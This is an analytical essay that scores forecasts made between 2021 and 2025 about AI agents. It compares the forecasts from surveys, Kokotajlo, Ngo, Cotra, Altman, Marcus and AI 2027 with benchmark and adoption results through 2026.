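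## Dated forecasts of 2021 to early 2025, scored

People who argued about tools and agents in the 2010s rarely gave dates. From 2021, as language models improved, forecasters began to predict what agents would do by a particular year. Several of those years have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### The scoring rule

To score a forecast, we need its original wording, the date it was made and its deadline. We also need to know which sense of arrival it concerns: a first attempt, a public product, reliable performance, or real work handed over. We count benchmark forecasts under reliable performance, although the scores are usually well short of "nearly every time". Each forecast gets one of four verdicts: right if events by the deadline roughly matched it, too early if the event hadn't happened by then, too late if it happened well before, and not yet due if the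 deadline is still to come.

Many forecasters gave a median, the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. Even a perfect forecaster's medians should be too early about half the time and too late the other half. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of bias compared with a run of misses in the same direction.

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the ones that did well. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Daniel Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 forecast, then listed some things he got wrong. Few people would have looked at the forecast again if most of it had failed. Bold predictions about the next year can be biased the other way, because the people who make them tend to expect the most from AI, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review. It checked 12 predictions about 2025 and found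 one correct and one partly correct. Nine of the other ten had expected too much. Surveys that put the same questions to many people are better evidence, so they come first here.

### What AI researchers expected in 2022 and 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks and got about 250 estimates per task. Two of the tasks are close to what coding agents do:

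- Build a website from a set of specifications that can take payments securely, "without more input from humans".
- Download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further) so that it does better on a chosen benchmark, given only a one-sentence description of the job.

The combined forecasts gave both tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could have an AI doing it within a year if it chose to. This standard is looser than any of the four senses of arrival, because the laboratory need not have built the system and nobody specified how often it had to work.

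Agents almost certainly met this standard early. By the end of 2025, the best agent had beaten the human reference score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems from METR that includes fine-tuning a small language model. RE-Bench supplies starting code, which the survey's task didn't, but an agent that can improve on expert work should be able to write a basic version from scratch. The payment site is harder to score because nobody seems to have published a test of that exact job. Building one with an existing payment service probably takes a developer a few days, and by September 2026 leading agents could finish tasks that take a person a work week about half the time. The researchers' dates were therefore probably late by at least a year or two.

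They expected research to take much longer. Their median forecast was 12 years for replicating a published machine-learning study and 19 years for conducting a new one and writing it up well enough for a leading conference. Neither date has arrived, though companies are already using agents for parts of this work.

The researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation, they put the date at 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. One possibility they suggested is that some people answered the occupation question by imagining when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. If so, AI researchers already expected a long delay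 between AI being able to do a job and employers using it for that job.

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress, as they did on the two coding tasks, though this set of forecasts is smaller. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at four AI results that have since been achieved, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given them an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events in general, had given them 9.7%. These were tests of answering questions, so they show that forecasters underestimated the models themselves, apart from what agents would do with them.

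### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, the website behind the AI Village, ran a survey with shorter deadlines. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025).

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1 and the result 1.13, where 1 is the human reference score. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, was 62%, well below the actual 82%.

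On the two benchmarks that matter most here, computer use improved faster than respondents expected and coding improved more slowly. On OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer tasks, they expected the best score to rise from 24.5% to 60%, and it reached 72.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, they expected a best score of 88%, and it reached 80.9%.

The missed coding forecast may reflect flaws in the test more than the limits of agents. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, so it thought that they hadn't held scores down. But OpenAI's later audit implies that a model that solved every sound problem would score only about 84%. To reach the forecast 88%, models would have had to pass some tests that they had no fair way to pass.

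Respondents also forecast the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue is some evidence that people were paying for useful work, but much of it came from chatbot subscriptions, so it is weak evidence of how much work people handed over to agents.

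Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, whereas researchers in the 2023 survey had estimated 2047. The respondents who expected it by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She pointed out that forecasters are usually criticized for the opposite, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

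### Kokotajlo in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It is an imaginary history of the following five years. He called it the most plausible detailed story he could manage, and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

His central idea was that people would build "bureaucracies" out of language models, meaning scaffolds that connect several prompts or models to do a job together. In the story, people in 2022 dream of an assistant that can buy them a USB stick, but the early systems aren't much use. In 2023 the excitement is "insane", and most of the new apps don't work. By 2024 models can write notes to themselves, but they drift off task. Developers can get impressive results, but for most tasks they can't yet get a system "to do OK all the time".

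This forecast describes Auto-GPT and its successors well, and is one of the few early ones to separate ability from reliability. In the 2024 passage, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that agents would fail because they lost track of what they were doing.

In the story's 2025, developers use reinforcement learning to train whole systems of models until they can play *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts. In 2026 the same method produces assistants that "finally work for various serious economic tasks". Kokotajlo was right that this kind of training would turn language models into useful agents, and right about the year companies would give them a substantial amount of real work. He was wrong about the tasks they would be trained on. An AI matched good human players at *Diplomacy* in late 2022, three years ahead of the story, and companies later trained agents mainly on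 code and mathematics. Asked what he would change, Kokotajlo said he would put less emphasis on video games.

He also wrote that by 2026 people would be successfully doing everything they had dreamed of doing with GPT-3. This forecast was too strong. Agents can shop, but several of the main products still have the user complete the payment.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims from the story's first three years. It found 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct and seven wrong. Accuracy fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year builds on the last. The grader spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. Most of the claims weren't about agents, but the grader's general impression was that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

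### Ngo in 2023

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo called a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short text or do a simple edit in Photoshop. A one-hour AGI would write articles and run errands online, and a one-month AGI could found a start-up.

In May 2023, Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and "a couple of years off" being one-hour AGIs. A one-hour AGI has to beat most experts at most hour-long work, which is much more demanding than METR's 50% time horizon for software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a software time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, so the estimate was right for software, but no system of that time came close to meeting the broader standard.

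In the comments, Ngo guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which would put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. That rate means doubling every 5.4 months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its latest figure of 3.6 months. Kokotajlo replied that growth would start slowly and speed up, partly because AI would begin to help with AI research. METR's measurements on software tasks so far support Kokotajlo.

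Ngo also listed things he thought more likely than not by the end of 2025. Three of them concern agents:

1. Beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. This was too early. A prediction market, Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, settled on "no" in January 2026. The word "any" makes this a very strict test, because one simple task that agents can't do is enough to fail it.
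2. Design, write and distribute whole apps without help, apart from the most complex ones. Coding agents could certainly make simple apps by then. But the best agents completed fewer than 5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, some of which were small games. Ngo gave no success rate, so the claim is right if an agent has to manage it sometimes and too early if a paying client has to accept the result.
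3. Remain worse than the best people at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". This was right, as anyone who watched the AI Village in 2025 could confirm.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld's two-minute tasks and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, whose median task takes about 48 times as long, as Import AI (2026) notes. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through those two points gives a score of about 60% on ten-minute tasks, the length in Ngo's prediction. This suggests that half a year after his deadline, a leading model would still have failed about four in ten of the tasks he had in mind, though the estimate is rough because the two tests differ in more than length.

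### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023

Later in 2023, Cotra and Kokotajlo discussed their forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, in *AI Timelines*. Each estimated how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). None of these dates has come. The 99% threshold also makes the forecasts hard to score from progress in coding, because agents could do nearly all software work and still be poor at animation or negotiation.

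Kokotajlo described a faster future in stages to find out what evidence would change the others' minds. A model that could read screenshots and output clicks and keystrokes would come in early 2024. A version trained as a general assistant would follow that summer, and people would leave it working in the background. He later explained in the comments on *AI Timelines* that this was a thought experiment, not his median forecast. Even so, it was close. Anthropic's computer-using model came out about seven months after the first stage was due. OpenAI's Operator came out four months after the second was due, though few people used it as he had described.

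Kokotajlo and Erdil also found a question to bet on. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to write and debug the code for most of them within four years, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. The forecasts are not yet due, but events strongly favour Kokotajlo. By October 2026, agents at OpenAI were finishing, without help, nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received.

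One commenter doubted that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs in four years, and used week-long software projects as a sample task. The commenter thought that language models lacked long-term memory and the ability to explore a problem over many days, and that add-ons like Auto-GPT wouldn't supply them. The commenter may still be right about the jobs, but agents now finish about half of METR's work-week tasks, helped by add-ons of that kind (notes, summaries and teams of agents).

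In later comments on the thread, Cotra reported errors in both directions. Performance on tasks of a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. But she had also "definitely expected" a product that would book flights, reserve restaurants and buy simple goods well enough for her to use it. She thought this would arrive at about the same time as agents that could do half an hour of coding, and before they could do more than an hour, but the coding agents came first.

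### Gates, Aschenbrenner, Altman and Marcus

In November 2023, Bill Gates wrote that within five years people would tell their devices what they wanted done instead of switching between apps. The forecast is about widespread public use, and its deadline is November 2028. Products that can do this exist, but most people still open apps themselves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He imagined a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that could join a company and use its software like a new colleague. 2027 is about a year away. Companies have started giving agents research tasks, as he expected, but agents still do badly on much other remote work.

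Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change how much companies produce. He was right that agents would join the workforce, since companies used coding agents in 2025, but his prediction about output was too early. Even at Anthropic, which had a strong reason to use its own agents, Claude led less than 1% of research and development work in February 2026. By August it led about a quarter, so Altman seems to have been wrong by less than a year for the companies best placed to use agents.

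The same month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted that companies would hype agents throughout 2025 but that agents would be far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. He was right, as the best agents still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's two-minute tasks at the end of the year, and GPT-5 reached 80% reliability only on software tasks of up to about 25 minutes. Marcus also predicted that no system would complete more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* judged that correct too.

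Marcus had an advantage, though, because "not this year" is usually a safe forecast for any dramatic change. Such a forecast also implies little about speed, because agents could be unreliable in December 2025 whether they were improving slowly or doubling their time horizon every four months.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI agents take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, distinguishes the story from the numerical forecasts published with it. The forecasts are fairer to score, since Lifland says in the interview that any particular detail of such a story is unlikely, giving the AIs' goals as an example.

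The title AI 2027 suggests a firmer date than its authors gave. Their median forecast for a superhuman coder, an AI that could do any coding task the best engineers do but much faster and more cheaply, was roughly 2028. By the end of 2025, Lifland's median for a similar milestone had moved to May 2031. The original forecast isn't due yet, so we can only check whether events are on schedule.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI progress is ahead of the AI 2027 forecast. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) His evidence is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled, which he says happened several months earlier than in AI 2027.

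Naam reaches the opposite conclusion two weeks later. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the tasks in the AI 2027 scenario are 111 times as long as those that agents could do inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those they could do inside Google.

These readings conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Mowshowitz compares how fast AI research is moving, while Naam compares the length of job an agent can do. Naam also compares results on real assignments with a forecast based on METR's cleaner tests. His ratios imply that agents in the scenario could do tasks of roughly 17 to 30 hours by the autumn of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon on METR's tests was eight to ten hours, the scenario's figure was about two to four times too high. At the recent doubling time, that is a delay of three to seven months.

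The result on OSWorld was similar. The forecast was that the leading agent would score about 80% by the end of 2025, but the best score at that point was 72.6%. Agents passed 80% by June 2026.

On the measures AI 2027 used, agents are a few months behind its scenario, and research may be a few months ahead of it. If both are true, agents have sped up research more than AI 2027 predicted for agents of this ability. Or METR's estimate, whose low end would mean almost no acceleration, may be too high. Neither explanation comes close to showing that the forecast has failed, and neither shows that a superhuman coder will arrive in 2028.

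### The verdicts together

| Forecast | Claim and deadline | Sense of arrival | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Even chance of building a payment site and fine-tuning a model by 2028 | Performance, no success rate given | Probably both feasible by 2026 | Too late |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | 60% on OSWorld by end of 2025 | Performance | 72.6% | Too late |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | Performance | 80.9% | Too early |
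| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Agents impressive but unreliable in 2024 | Reliable performance | Low scores, frequent loops | Right |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Assistants do serious economic work in 2026 | Real work | Yes in coding and AI research, less elsewhere | Right |
| Ngo, 2023 | Any ten-minute computer task by end of 2025 | Reliable performance | Many simple failures | Too early |
| Ngo, 2023 | People still better at multi-day plans at end of 2025 | Reliable performance | Agents drifted off task | Right |
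| Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, 2023 | 99% of remote jobs automatable by about 2027, 2036 or 2063 | Reliable performance | Large gaps outside software | Not yet due |
| Gates, 2023 | Agents replace switching between apps by 2028 | Public product in general use | Products exist, habits mostly unchanged | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Drop-in remote worker by 2027 | Real work | Partial, mostly in research and coding | Not yet due |
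| Altman, 2025 | Agents materially change companies' output in 2025 | Real work | Under 1% of Anthropic's research work in February 2026 | Too early |
| Marcus, 2025 | Agents far from reliable in 2025 | Reliable performance | More than a quarter of short computer tasks failed | Right |
| AI 2027, 2025 | About 80% on OSWorld by end of 2025 | Performance | 72.6%, and 85.4% in June 2026 | Too early |
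| AI 2027, 2025 | Superhuman coder, median 2028 | Reliable performance | A few months behind on task length | Not yet due |

### Where people went wrong

Forecasters' accuracy depended a good deal on what they meant by arrival. They tended to be about right, or too cautious, about whether agents could do a task at a stated success rate. They were more often too early when the claim required an agent to succeed every time or to change how people work. Ngo's ten-minute prediction failed because it said "any", and Altman's because it said "materially". Cotra's missing travel agent is a similar case, because she was waiting for one good enough to use, which was a question of trust as much as ability.

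Bigger projects fit the same pattern. *Hurtling through 2026* checked whether an AI had planned a wedding from start to finish and found no example that came close, although companies would have good reason to sell such a service. It attributed this to agents' poor reliability and judgement.

Revenue is an exception, with forecasters who were about right on test scores expecting only half of what came in. People evidently found AI worth paying for sooner than the forecasters thought. But a subscriber who checks every answer is using AI as a tool, so high revenue is compatible with a slow handover to agents.

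The kind of work also mattered, though the evidence is less clear. Over several years, coding agents came sooner than Cotra expected and personal assistants later. Over the single year 2025, forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting too much on the coding benchmark and too little on OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark. These findings are easy to reconcile because OSWorld's tasks are short and a script checks the result. When an agent buys a plane ticket, the website may block it and it can't easily reverse the payment, and OSWorld tests neither problem. Forecasters therefore seem to have misjudged how useful an assistant with a given computer-use score would be more than they misjudged the score itself.

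In forecasts for 2025 alone, people who expected very powerful AI soon did about as well as those who expected it later. Over longer periods, those who expected fast progress have predicted AI's abilities better. Kokotajlo's 2021 story holds up well, while AI researchers in general and the superforecasters underestimated the chance of things that soon happened. Erdil's estimate of 15 years until an AI can code somebody else's experiments already looks far too long.

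The sceptics did better at predicting what would hold agents back. One participant in the later comments on *AI Timelines* recalled many of them arguing that AI would take much longer to affect the world because it was too unreliable and risky for people to use, and admitted to having been too dismissive of the argument. Epoch AI reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the same point, saying that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but take as long to become useful as people with long timelines expect. That was a fair summary of 2025, but it fits 2026 less well inside the AI companies.
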